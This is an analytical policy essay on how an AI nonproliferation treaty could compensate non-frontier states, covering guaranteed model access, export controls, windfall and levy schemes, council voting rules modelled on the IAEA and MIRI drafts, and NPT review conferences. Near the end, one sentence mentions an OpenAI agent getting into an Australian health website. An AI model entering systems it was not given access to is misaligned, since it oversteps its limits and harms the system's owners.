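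Companies also choose to restrict access to some models. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic gave it to far fewer customers. When it announced their successors in November, it said organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2. This caution is reasonable because, as Zafar notes, an earlier version, Mythos Preview, found flaws in every major operating system and web browser. But a bank in Nairobi runs the same operating systems as one in New York, and whichever gets the model first can fix the flaws first. A state that had given up building such models would have a strong claim to use them for defence.

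American rules on chips have changed just as abruptly. The short-lived Diffusion Rule would have limited about 120 countries, including Poland and Switzerland, to roughly 50,000 advanced chips each over two years. In April 2025 Washington blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, but it relented in July. In December President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a quarter of the revenue. A government planning a data centre could not have relied on any of these terms lasting until it was built.

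On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. They would apply when a company deploys a restricted model on computers abroad, but not when foreigners use the model through an API, a website or an app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology that developers had already released openly would be exempt, and open-source exports would need only a simpler licence. China would ban some exports outright, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Days later, a social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them overseas, as *China won't stop its AI from going global*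 (2026) reports.

The draft is more permissive than the American order of June, and exporters can at least see in advance what it covers. But they would need a licence to give a foreign customer the model itself, while the kind of access that China could switch off would be unrestricted.

### Are open models enough?

Dennis and colleagues take seriously the possibility that formal sharing is redundant. Prices for using AI have fallen quickly, and in early 2025 most of the world could already download models close to the frontier. The case for redundancy has since grown stronger, because the best open models are now only about four months behind the best closed ones. That delay would matter little to a health ministry that needs a model to summarise patient records.

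This abundance depends on a few companies and the governments that regulate them. AsiaOne cites a Reuters report that Chinese officials talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI in July about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. At about the same time, Trivium China Podcast said that Washington was moving to restrict Chinese open models from entering the United States. Nobody can take back a model that people have already downloaded, but its developer can decline to release the next one, and the downloaded model would fall behind newer ones within a year or so.

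A nonproliferation treaty would reduce access to open models. An abstaining state could break its promise just by downloading one above the agreed level, and a ban like the one Hendrycks and colleagues suggest for virology would prevent the release of some open models. An effective treaty would therefore cut abstaining states off from the most capable open models, and guaranteed access would have to replace what they had lost, even though open models make such a guarantee look unnecessary today.

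A foreign supplier can also do more damage by cutting off AI than by cutting off nuclear fuel. A reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings, so a government has time to find another supplier. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 on the day the order arrived. The harm was limited because they could switch to older Claude models or to a competitor. A country whose tax office or hospitals relied on one model, with no equivalent available elsewhere, would be in a much weaker position, and the supplier could use that to demand the country's support on unrelated matters.

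A promise from the same supplier would help a state little unless it could enforce the promise or had an alternative. Open models will probably serve most states well for ordinary work. The guarantee matters most for the capabilities that developers are least willing to release, such as finding software flaws and designing drugs.

### What an enforceable clause would need

The clause would have to define the level of service a state is owed. A fixed level of capability would soon be out of date, so the standard should follow the frontier, for example by promising access to any model within three months of its going on sale in the supplier's own country. A six-month delay would currently leave states with worse models than the open ones they can use for free. A standard based on sales would not cover developers' best models if they were kept for internal use, so the clause might also need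 to guarantee particular services, such as security testing for hospitals and power grids.

The volume, price and reliability of access also matter. Dennis and colleagues calculated that in January 2025 a $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Cloud contracts commonly promise 99.9 per cent availability, which allows less than nine hours of interruption a year. The shutdown in June lasted about 50 times that limit.

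Suppliers need some grounds for refusing access. A model that could help design a pathogen should not go to everyone, and a state that breaks its promise to abstain should lose some of its access. The clause could limit refusals to a short list of such grounds and require suppliers to apply the same test to domestic users. Under that rule, the United States could have suspended Fable 5 for everyone if it was unsafe, but could not have excluded people for being foreign.

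Governments will want a general exception for national security, which could undo the access guarantees. WTO rules let a country restrict trade when it considers this necessary for its essential security interests. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that WTO panels could review some of these claims, but the United States has rejected that view. An AI treaty would have to specify who decides whether the exception applies.

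States would need a way to appeal when a supplier cuts off access. Trade disputes often take years, and a model would be obsolete by then, so an access panel would have to rule within weeks and include technical experts cleared to see secret evidence. If the supplier gave no reasons by a deadline, access would resume automatically, a default like the one for training runs in the early MIRI draft. The panel would sometimes restore access to dangerous capabilities because a government was slow or unwilling to reveal a source, so the most hazardous ones might need the opposite default.

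A ruling would not protect other states from a political cut-off if the company's own government ordered it to disobey the ruling. Anthropic complied at once with its government's order in June, although it disagreed, and any American company would have to do the same. The frontier states would therefore need to write the guarantee into their export control laws. A later Congress could repeal such a law, so a reserve outside the supplier's territory would be worth having.

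The guarantee might work like the fuel bank. Developers could deposit encrypted copies of their models at data centres in several other countries. An international official would release the key if a supplier cut off a state in good standing for a reason not on the list. The state could then keep using the model, with safeguards in place, through a licensed operator like the ones Belfield describes. The copies would need to be in more than one region. Stauffacher reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 interrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

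An AI reserve would be better than a uranium reserve in one respect, because using a model doesn't consume it. But the reserve would need enough chips to serve a whole country and new models every few months, and a thief could copy everything in it. Security is still weak even at the AI companies, so for now a reserve would be safest if it held models a generation old.

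## What money would frontier developers owe the rest of the world?

A supplier can cut off access to a model, but it can't take back money that a government has already spent. Dennis and colleagues add that money is more flexible than chips or access, because a country can use it to buy computing power or to build clinics. The difficulty is getting developers to pay. Under the best-known scheme, a company would pay substantial sums only after AI had made it extraordinarily rich.

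### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes that an AI company sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of its profits if they ever reach a set fraction of world output. The company would sign while such profits were still unlikely, so the promise would cost it little at the time. An independent distributor would receive the money, ideally to benefit people everywhere, and could sue a company that failed to pay.

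Each rate applies only to the profit within its band, as with income tax. O'Keefe and colleagues offer the rates as an illustration, not a firm proposal. The table assumes world output of $120 trillion, roughly today's level.

| Profit as a share of world output | Profit in dollars | Rate | Owed by a company earning 2% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1% | Up to $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| 0.1–1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
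| 1–10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% | $240 billion |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% | $0 |

A company with profits of $2.4 trillion a year, or 2 per cent of world output, would owe $250.8 billion, about 10 per cent of those profits. That is more than the roughly $212 billion rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Shared equally among everyone alive, the payment would come to about $31 each.

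With its current finances, Anthropic would owe nothing. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company took in $17 billion between July and September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Its costs exceeded that revenue, leaving an operating loss of $567 million. The net loss was $23.3 billion, mainly because of an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.

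Anthropic had made its first operating profit in the previous quarter, as Williams (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*. The profit was $974 million, and four such quarters would total about a thirtieth of the $120 billion at which payments begin. Even if Anthropic had no costs, its profit for a year at the latest revenue rate would be only $68 billion.

Google's parent company, Alphabet, would probably owe a few hundred million dollars, at 1 per cent of its profits above the threshold. It earned about $132 billion after tax in 2025, mostly from advertising, and the clause counts all of a company's profits before income tax.

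Payments depend on profits, and frontier companies are spending their revenue on more computing power. According to Nolan, Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion, mostly on computing power and infrastructure. A developer could therefore pull further ahead of abstaining states for years without owing them anything.

### Other ways to collect

A levy on revenue would raise money immediately. A 1 per cent levy would have cost Anthropic $170 million for the third quarter, despite its loss. Governments could also tax computing power, most easily by charging the few companies that make advanced chips. This tax would also slightly discourage large training runs.

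A country can tax a foreign developer's local sales without the frontier state's consent, but the frontier state can retaliate. In June 2025 Canada scrapped a 3 per cent tax on large technology companies' digital revenue after President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Such a tax would also raise little in a poor country, because people there buy little AI.

Equity also avoids the problem of low profits, because shares in a company that loses money can still be valuable. Dennis and colleagues describe a multilateral version of the AI Growth Bond, which Casey, Roy and Rockall proposed in 2024. A public body, perhaps one set up by several governments, would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain and pay the dividends to people abroad. Its holdings would grow if AI companies did, so it would probably have the most to pay out when AI was disrupting the most jobs. But somebody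 would have to pay for the shares, and fast-growing technology companies often pay no dividends for years.

Dennis and colleagues also consider taxing AI profits at home and raising foreign aid, but doubt that voters would support this. Only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. Their alternative is a multilateral fund, financed jointly by frontier states and developers, that would make grants to poorer countries.

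In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a small fund of this kind, a Global Fund on AI with a target of $3 billion, to build skills and computing capacity in developing countries. The Windfall Trust, a project that began at the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, aims more broadly to create a worldwide safety net for people who lose their livelihoods to AI. Neither the UN fund nor the trust could compel anyone to contribute.

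The companies' own plans are larger. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits the company to putting 5 per cent of its shares into a new fund, if stockholders approve. The board could add another 2 per cent for every 50 per cent rise in the company's value above a baseline. At the $350 billion valuation that Fortune (2026) reported in January, before most of the year's growth, 5 per cent would be worth $17.5 billion. The fund might give to charities or directly to "specific populations", but Anthropic doesn't promise any of the money to people outside the United States. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money.

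| Scheme | Who pays | On what base | Who receives | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Companies that sign | Profits above 0.1% of world output | People worldwide, through a distributor | Courts, if the distributor sues |
| Revenue or compute levy | Developers or chip makers | Sales, or chips sold | Whoever the treaty names | National tax authorities |
| Multilateral AI Growth Bond | Governments that buy the shares | Dividends and share value | People abroad | The fund, as a shareholder |
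| Multilateral fund | Frontier states and developers | Agreed contributions | Poorer countries | Only the treaty's members, if it is binding |
| UN Global Fund on AI | Voluntary donors | None | Developing countries | Nobody |
| Windfall Trust | Voluntary donors | None fixed | People who lose work, in any country | Nobody |
| Anthropic's fund | Anthropic's stockholders | 5% of shares, perhaps more later | Undecided | Anthropic's board |

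### Seabed mining and influenza vaccines

Governments have asked industries such as seabed mining and influenza vaccine manufacturing to pay the rest of the world for using something that all states share or supply. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, signed in 1982, declared the minerals of the international seabed "the common heritage of mankind" and set charges for a mining industry that did not yet exist. A mining company could pay either 5 per cent of the value of its metals for ten years and 12 per cent after that, or a lower charge plus a share of its net proceeds.

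The United States and several other industrial countries objected to these terms. A new agreement in 1994 set the rates aside and left the International Seabed Authority to negotiate new ones. In 2025 the Authority was still negotiating, and no company had paid royalties because none had begun commercial mining. The United States has never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining licences under American law.

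The convention also requires coastal states to pay for oil and minerals they extract from their own continental shelves beyond 200 nautical miles. Payments start at 1 per cent of production in the sixth year and reach 7 per cent in the twelfth. No state had made a payment by 2025.

The influenza scheme originated in 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization (WHO), complaining that foreign companies used them to make vaccines Indonesians couldn't afford. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework four years later. Manufacturers that use WHO's network of influenza laboratories now contribute about $28 million a year, half of what the network was estimated to cost, divided according to their sales of influenza products. Most of the money helps countries prepare for a pandemic.

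Companies that receive virus samples also sign contracts promising a share of their vaccines or other products in a pandemic. WHO has secured more than 400 million doses this way, although no influenza pandemic had tested the contracts by 2025. The framework is therefore a partial exception to the poor record of benefit-sharing in health that Wiaterek and Snoeij describe.

The seabed royalties depended on future production, while the influenza contribution was due every year. Manufacturers also had a reason to pay, because they needed viruses that other countries could withhold. In AI, the closest thing non-frontier states can withhold is access to their markets, and the European Union's market is worth far more than Kenya's.

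An AI treaty could copy the formula by charging developers half the cost of its inspectors. The IAEA's regular budget is a little over €400 million a year. If Anthropic alone paid half that amount, it would spend about 0.3 per cent of its revenue at the latest rate. Frontier developers could easily afford this, but the money would pay for checking compliance and do little to compensate states for what they had given up.

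### Could a developer avoid paying?

Companies already avoid tax by moving profits between subsidiaries, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group, wherever it earned them. A company that already owed the money could not lawfully pay everything out as dividends first, and if it sold its AI to an outsider, the proceeds would count as profit. These are good answers to deliberate evasion, but they don't help when the profits go to suppliers that never signed, such as chipmakers.

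Taxation by the home state is a bigger threat to foreign recipients. Their claim has little political support in America, where the argument is about how much Americans should get. *Who Gets the AI Money?* (Hembree, 2026) reports that President Trump wants the American public to have a cut of the AI boom. In a poll described in *‘The fate of humanity must not be decided behind closed doors’* (Collins, 2026), 69 per cent of Americans supported putting half of AI companies' stock into a national fund. Elon Musk has promised every child in America a share in SpaceX, which also develops AI, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has also proposed a national fund, in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026).

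The companies also have reasons to please their own government first. Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* that the companies present sharing wealth as a response to how AI could disrupt people's work. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that the companies may be seeking protection from regulation and Chinese competition.

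*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) argues that a private contract can send money abroad more easily than most taxes can. But it also suggests excusing companies from payment when their taxes and payments under the clause together exceed a reasonable limit. The American government could then reduce foreigners' share to nothing by raising its own taxes. To prevent this, a treaty would need to set a minimum payment that companies owe however much tax they pay at home.

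Directors' duties to shareholders are less of an obstacle than they first appear. American courts usually defer to directors' business judgement, including on gifts, and they judge a promise by its expected cost when the company made it. For a company with a 1 per cent chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, the 2019 paper puts that cost at $649 million in present value, about 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. At a 10 per cent chance, the cost is $6.5 billion. Directors would find that harder to defend, so their duties become more of an obstacle as AI companies grow.

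Anthropic has more freedom to make such payments because it is a public benefit corporation. It says in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests with those of people its conduct affects and with its stated purpose. This allows generosity but does not require any particular payment. Anthropic also explains that, under corporate law, only stockholders have the right to sue directors, so a foreign government could not rely on the company's purpose to obtain money.

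OpenAI has already abandoned a promise similar to the Windfall Clause. It capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment and promised anything above that to its non-profit parent. OpenAI removed the cap in October 2025, when it became a public benefit corporation, and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 per cent instead. That stake may prove more valuable than the cap, but the company and its investors changed the terms without asking the people the cap was supposed to benefit. The legal scholar Jesse Fried doubts that the new structure solves the problem of protecting a company's mission from its investors, according to Fortune (2026).

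### Would the payments make AI safer?

A fund could help the victims of an accident, but only if they survived and the developer still had money. The Windfall Clause can't replace safety standards or inspections, because a careless company would owe the same share of its profits as a careful one.

A windfall clause might still reduce the temptation to cut corners, because the winner of a race would keep less of the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) models competing companies and finds that they would benefit from joining in a wide range of scenarios, and would join more often when the competition was more dangerous. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* argues instead that the clause would mainly benefit a company's managers and concentrate wealth and power in their hands. If managers directed the donations, winning could become more attractive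 to them. The disagreement is largely about who controls the money, and Anthropic's plan to hold its fund in a wholly owned company does little to answer the second paper's argument.

### Would a state abstain for an uncertain payment?

Suppose Kenya's government thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that some company will earn 2 per cent of world output, and a 50 per cent chance that the company would then pay. Kenya's expected payment falls from $31 a head to about $1.50, or some $85 million a year for the whole country. Kenya might accept, since it has no frontier laboratory to give up, much as Saint Lucia signed the NPT without getting anything in return. France or South Korea, which could more plausibly build one, would want much more.

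The promise would also be hardest to enforce when the most money was due. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that very advanced AI might let the leading country break almost any commitment with few consequences. Other governments might refuse a deal just because they expected this. The same post distinguishes sharing benefits from sharing power, and says a state asked to give up its own advanced AI programme may demand some power as well as benefits.

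Its suggested remedies include putting valuable assets in escrow, where a third party would hold them and hand them over if the leader defaulted. Shares in an American company would be poor security, because the US government could block their transfer or the payment of dividends. Cash or gold held in another country would be safer.

The post also suggests small steps that each side can reverse. An abstaining state could insist that payments begin the year it signed, and resume its own training runs as soon as one was missed. But after several years without a frontier laboratory, it would restart far behind.

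## What say would non-frontier states have in decisions?

If non-frontier states received only access and money, the US and Chinese governments and a few companies would still make the important choices. A state that gives up its own advanced AI programme may also want a say in how the leaders set limits, approve training runs and release models. Few states have such a say now. Stauffacher cites a 2024 UN count in which 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none of the main international initiatives on AI governance.

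### Five grades of influence

A say in decisions can mean anything from receiving a report to stopping a training run.

| Grade | What a state can do | Existing example | AI proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being informed | Learn what the leaders are doing | UN scientific panel on AI | Duty to report serious incidents |
| Being consulted | Give its view before others decide | UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | States invited to debates under the later MIRI draft |
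| Voting on standards | Help set general rules | IAEA Board of Governors | Board of the 2023 certification scheme |
| Voting on particular training runs or releases | Help approve or refuse a project | Intelsat's investors, who voted on buying satellites | Exemptions from the training cap in the earlier MIRI draft |
| Veto | Stop a decision alone | Permanent members of the UN Security Council | The United States and China in the later MIRI draft, or holders of a key under Belfield's multiparty control |

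The largest step is from voting on standards to voting on individual training runs. A government that can vote on a training run can delay a particular company's product, and it will want to see technical details before it votes.

### How the IAEA's Board votes

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 seats. Each year the outgoing Board fills about 13 of them, starting with the ten members it considers most advanced in nuclear technology. If any of eight world regions has no state among those ten, the Board adds the most advanced member from that region. The agency's full membership elects states from across the regions to the other 22 seats for two-year terms. Each Board member has one vote. Budget decisions need a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, while most other decisions, including a finding that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, need a simple majority.

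The advanced states got reserved seats because they were going to supply most of the agency's uranium, equipment and money. When governments drafted its statute in the 1950s, these states did not want a majority of recipients to decide how the agency used these resources. In return, the regional rule guarantees Africa and Latin America a reserved seat each. Politics can also affect who gets these seats. In 1977 the Board gave Africa's seat to Egypt instead of South Africa, which had the more advanced nuclear industry but was under apartheid.

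No member of the IAEA's Board of Governors has a veto. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against and stayed in the agency after losing, but the vote was about Iran, and the Board has no authority over Russian or Chinese warheads. An AI council with the same rules would spend much of its time on American and Chinese laboratories, so both countries would have far more to lose from being outvoted.

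### Votes by investment and votes by veto

At Intelsat, the satellite organisation, votes were based on investment. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), an informal survey that relies partly on language models, describes the voting rule in Intelsat's interim agreement. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5 per cent, which required some European support. After 60 days the extra share fell to 8.5 per cent, which the United States could get without European support. The United States could therefore block any important decision, while the Europeans could only delay one by 60 days.

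The permanent agreements of 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the satellites and required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. The United States accepted this formula, under which the American share gradually fell to about a quarter by the 1980s as other countries' traffic grew. It could then no longer block a substantive decision alone.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would allocate votes by equity. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries important to the chip industry: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and other countries in good standing would receive equity and other benefits. A companion essay, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, judges this design more feasible than a UN-led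 project, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. Allocating votes by equity favors countries that can contribute money or chip factories, and would give Kenya very little say.

A substantive resolution in the UN Security Council needs nine of 15 votes, and any of the five permanent members, which are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states, can veto it. Wang, in *Preparing the UN Security Council for Today's Challenges*, describes the veto as a concession made to get the victors of the Second World War to take part. Australia and other smaller states opposed the veto at the founding conference in 1945, then gave way because the great powers would not join without it. They preferred an unequal organisation to none, and the non-aligned states made a similar choice about the NPT in 1968.

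### The two MIRI councils

MIRI's researchers have drafted one council that could outvote the leading AI states and another that could not. The first appears in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Executive Council would have 15 members: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten states elected by all the treaty's parties, with a fair spread across regions. Each member would have one vote, and no member would have a veto. A simple majority would decide most matters, including whether to send inspectors to a suspected site.

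An exemption from the ban on large training runs would need ten votes, two-thirds of the council. Six members could therefore block an exemption, so the United States and China would need four allies to do it. The ten elected members could grant one even if all five permanent members objected. Exemptions would cover kinds of activity, such as medicine. The agency's staff would handle individual training runs below the cap, so even under this draft governments would not vote on each run.

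The Director-General, who heads the agency's staff, would have considerable power. The council could appoint or recall this person by a two-thirds vote, and the term would be four years, renewable once. The Director-General would have to judge any exempted activity safe. If waiting posed a security risk, they could also immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring or the boundaries of banned research for 30 days. The council would first seek consensus on keeping such a change in force. If it had not reached consensus after 24 hours, a majority of the members present and voting would decide. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could be enough to keep tighter limits on laboratories worldwide.

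In the later version, by Scher and colleagues, only the United States and China would start with seats on the council, and each would have a veto. These two could invite other states to join a debate and see sensitive information, but not to vote. Every signatory would still have people in the division that defines banned research, and could request an inspection. Scher and colleagues argue that a small council can change the rules faster and that power over the agreement should reflect geopolitical realities. They expect the council to add states with significant power or particular leverage over AI, which would probably favour the Netherlands, with its chip-making machines, over Nigeria. Only council members would pay for the regular budget, whereas the earlier draft charges every party.

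### The arithmetic of a 35-seat council

Suppose an AI council had 35 seats, like the IAEA's Board, with one each for the United States and China and 33 for non-frontier states. If all *n* members vote and a measure needs *p* votes to pass, *n* − *p* + 1 votes against will block it.

| Rule | Votes to pass | Votes to block | Can the other 33 pass a measure that both frontier states oppose? |
|---|---|---|---|
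| Simple majority | 18 | 18 | Yes, with 18 of the 33 |
| Two-thirds | 24 | 12 | Yes, with 24 of the 33 |
| Simple majority, and both frontier states agree | 18, including 16 of the 33 | One frontier state, or 18 others | No |
| Two-thirds, and both frontier states agree | 24, including 22 of the 33 | One frontier state, or 12 others | No |

If abstentions don't count, a decision needs fewer votes to pass. With 11 members abstaining and two not voting, as happened in the Iran vote, 12 votes make a majority and 15 make two-thirds.

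If both frontier states must agree to a decision, either one can defeat a measure that the other 34 council members support. How much this veto helps them depends on whether training runs are allowed or banned by default. If runs are lawful unless the council forbids them, the United States can use its veto to protect every American run. If runs above a cap are banned unless the council permits them, the United States can block a Chinese run but can't use its veto to get its own approved. Under a two-thirds rule, 12 non-frontier states could then refuse an American run even if both frontier states wanted it. A negotiator for Brazil or Indonesia might therefore gain more from a ban with exemptions than from extra seats on the council.

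### What the United Nations offers in 2026

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a forum for governments and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 experts, according to UN India. Its job is to assess evidence without recommending policy, and the United States voted against appointing its members in February 2026. In June the panel warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm", according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Governments with no AI institute of their own can compare the panel's reports with what the companies say, but the panel has no power to demand data from a laboratory.

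The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It was not intended to produce a treaty, GDN Online reported. Its clearest achievement was attendance, since 111 of the countries present had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General Guterres urged states to develop a framework within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include independent oversight, more openness about serious incidents and near misses, and common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next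 day that the companies must be accountable too.

The panel publishes and the Dialogue discusses, but neither can bind a government or a company, and the framework does not yet exist. Guterres called for the framework to be "principles-based", in a speech quoted in Dominican Republic Post's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026), so it might not bind anyone even if states finished it on time. He leaves office at the end of December, and his successor would have to take it up. The Security Council can bind all UN members, but only if neither the United States nor China vetoes the decision.

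Asked at the summit whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said yes, and that this had to be a condition of the sale. A state could demand this as a customer without a seat on any council, especially if it bought together with its neighbours. The switch would give Barbados a veto over the use of AI there but would not affect training in California. A similar switch in Australia would not have kept OpenAI's agent out of the Australian health website, because the agent did not get in through anything Australia had bought.

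### Strong votes or full membership?

Forethought's survey describes the trade-offs between voting rules. States join readily when every member must consent, but such bodies decide slowly. Majority voting is faster but deters states that expect to lose. Weighted voting attracts powerful states but gives the others little protection against decisions they oppose. An AI treaty needs the United States and China most, and they would expect to be outvoted under majority voting.

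According to the survey, the International Seabed Authority is a cautionary example because its lack of weighted voting kept the United States out. That explanation is doubtful. The United States stayed out even after the 1994 agreement on seabed mining offered it a guaranteed seat on the Authority's council, where a majority of any one of several groups of states can block a substantive decision. Generous voting rights may be necessary to attract a leading state, but they were not enough in this case.

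States without real votes can still have reason to forgo frontier AI, so the other half of the dilemma is overstated. Non-nuclear states have never had a vote on anyone's arsenal, yet nearly all joined the NPT. But their promise was fixed in 1968, whereas a limit on training compute would have to keep falling. A state that signed without a vote would be agreeing to whatever limits the leaders later chose. It therefore has a much stronger claim to vote on those limits than on when an American company releases a product.

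One compromise would have the council vote on safety thresholds, such as the amount of training compute that triggers testing, the tests a model must pass and the incidents a developer must report. Companies and their governments would still decide on prices, customers and ordinary uses. Stauffacher's similar plan would base its few binding rules on what a system can do, not on who built it, and the UN's scientific panel would review the threshold on a fixed schedule.

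Technical and commercial decisions would be hard to keep separate. A stricter test can delay a release for months, and a country with its own AI companies, such as France, might vote for one because it hurt American rivals. The United States could also dismiss any rule it disliked as commercial. Both abuses would be harder if standards applied to whole classes of models, including those built in the voters' own countries, and if the technical staff had to publish reasons for each change.

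The council could also make limits harder to loosen than to adopt. A new limit would need a majority that included both frontier states, so neither could be bound by a limit it had rejected. Loosening a limit would take two-thirds of all 35 members, with no veto, so 12 non-frontier states could block the leaders from loosening limits they had already accepted. The leaders could still leave the treaty, but that would have worse consequences for them than casting a veto. They would also know in advance that limits would be hard to loosen, so they would probably agree to fewer and looser ones.

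## Can review conferences and expiry dates hold the leaders to their promises?

A seat on a council gives a state little influence if the leading states ignore their commitments. The NPT gave non-nuclear states two ways to press the nuclear powers on disarmament. One was a conference every five years to review how the treaty was working. The other was an expiry date, which meant that after 25 years a majority of the parties had to decide whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they made it permanent, largely in exchange for new promises and more thorough reviews.

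### The vote of 1995

The superpowers wanted the nuclear nonproliferation treaty to be permanent. *A subtle call to greatness* (Craig, Ruzicka and Egeland, 2025) recounts how Italy, Switzerland and others refused in the 1960s to commit themselves permanently without firmer guarantees of disarmament. The 25-year term was a compromise that gave the non-nuclear states a date on which they could refuse to extend the treaty.

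When the date came, several governments wanted to keep that power. Indonesia proposed rolling periods of 25 years, Nigeria a single fixed term and Venezuela an extension of only five years. The United States campaigned hard for a permanent extension without conditions. American officials proposed moving the conference from Geneva to New York, where more small states had diplomats, and Pacific microstates joined the treaty in time to take part. The US Department of Energy, which builds American nuclear weapons, paid for Palau's representative to fly in. The conference drew 174 states, compared with 84 in 1990. President Clinton sent tough messages to Egypt and to Mexico, whose economy an American aid package had just rescued. Venezuela's ambassador resigned when his government dropped its opposition.

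The threat to withhold consent was also weaker than it looked. Thomas Graham, who led the American diplomatic effort, had argued since 1989 that the treaty would continue if the conference failed to agree. A government that held out would have angered the United States without being sure of ending the treaty. After the Cold War, countries such as Germany and Italy, which could have built a bomb, also saw much less reason to keep that option.

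The non-nuclear states got commitments in return for making the NPT permanent. *The NPT in 1995* (Kimball and Rydell, 2020) describes a package that Indonesia and South Africa helped design. It called for a treaty banning nuclear tests by September 1996, talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to cut arsenals. It also gave the review conferences more preparation time and a mandate to consider future steps as well as past progress. A resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction won over the Arab states. Canada's ambassador, Christopher Westdal, called the result "permanence with accountability".

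Craig and colleagues call it a face-saving exercise, since none of the disarmament promises was legally binding. That is a little harsh, because the test ban treaty did open for signature on time. But it has never entered into force, and talks on a fissile material treaty have never begun. Switzerland had told the conference that it expected both treaties to be in force by 2000.

A majority could decide on the extension, but review conferences by custom adopt their conclusions by consensus. The non-nuclear states therefore gave up a decision on which they could outvote the nuclear powers, and got a stronger version of a process that any nuclear power could block. Craig and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know whether holding out would have produced more disarmament.

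### The promises of 2000 and 2010

The next conference, in 2000, went better than many expected. The nuclear-weapon states gave an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate their arsenals, and all parties agreed on 13 practical steps toward disarmament. One step was to preserve the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Russian missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. The 2005 conference spent much of its time on procedural disputes and agreed on nothing of substance.

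In 2010 the parties adopted a 64-point plan that included 22 actions on disarmament. CNDP's *NPT Analysis of Outcome* (2017) calls these more concrete than the 13 steps but notes that they had no timetable. The nuclear powers only had to report on their progress by 2014, so that the 2015 conference could review it. That conference collapsed when the United States rejected a plan for talks on the Middle East zone. In 2022 Russia blocked agreement over references to its occupation of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant.

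In both years, one nuclear power kept the conference from reaching agreement over a regional dispute, and no nuclear power had to vote publicly against disarmament. Before 1995, the non-nuclear states had refused to agree in 1980 and 1990 because they thought the nuclear powers had done too little.

### How the 2026 conference failed

About 130 states met in New York for four weeks for the 2026 NPT review conference. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, circulated a draft early to leave more time for negotiation. The draft shrank from 13 pages to eight by its final version, according to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026). The United States, Russia and China argued openly about one another's arsenals, but all five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce the number and role of their weapons.

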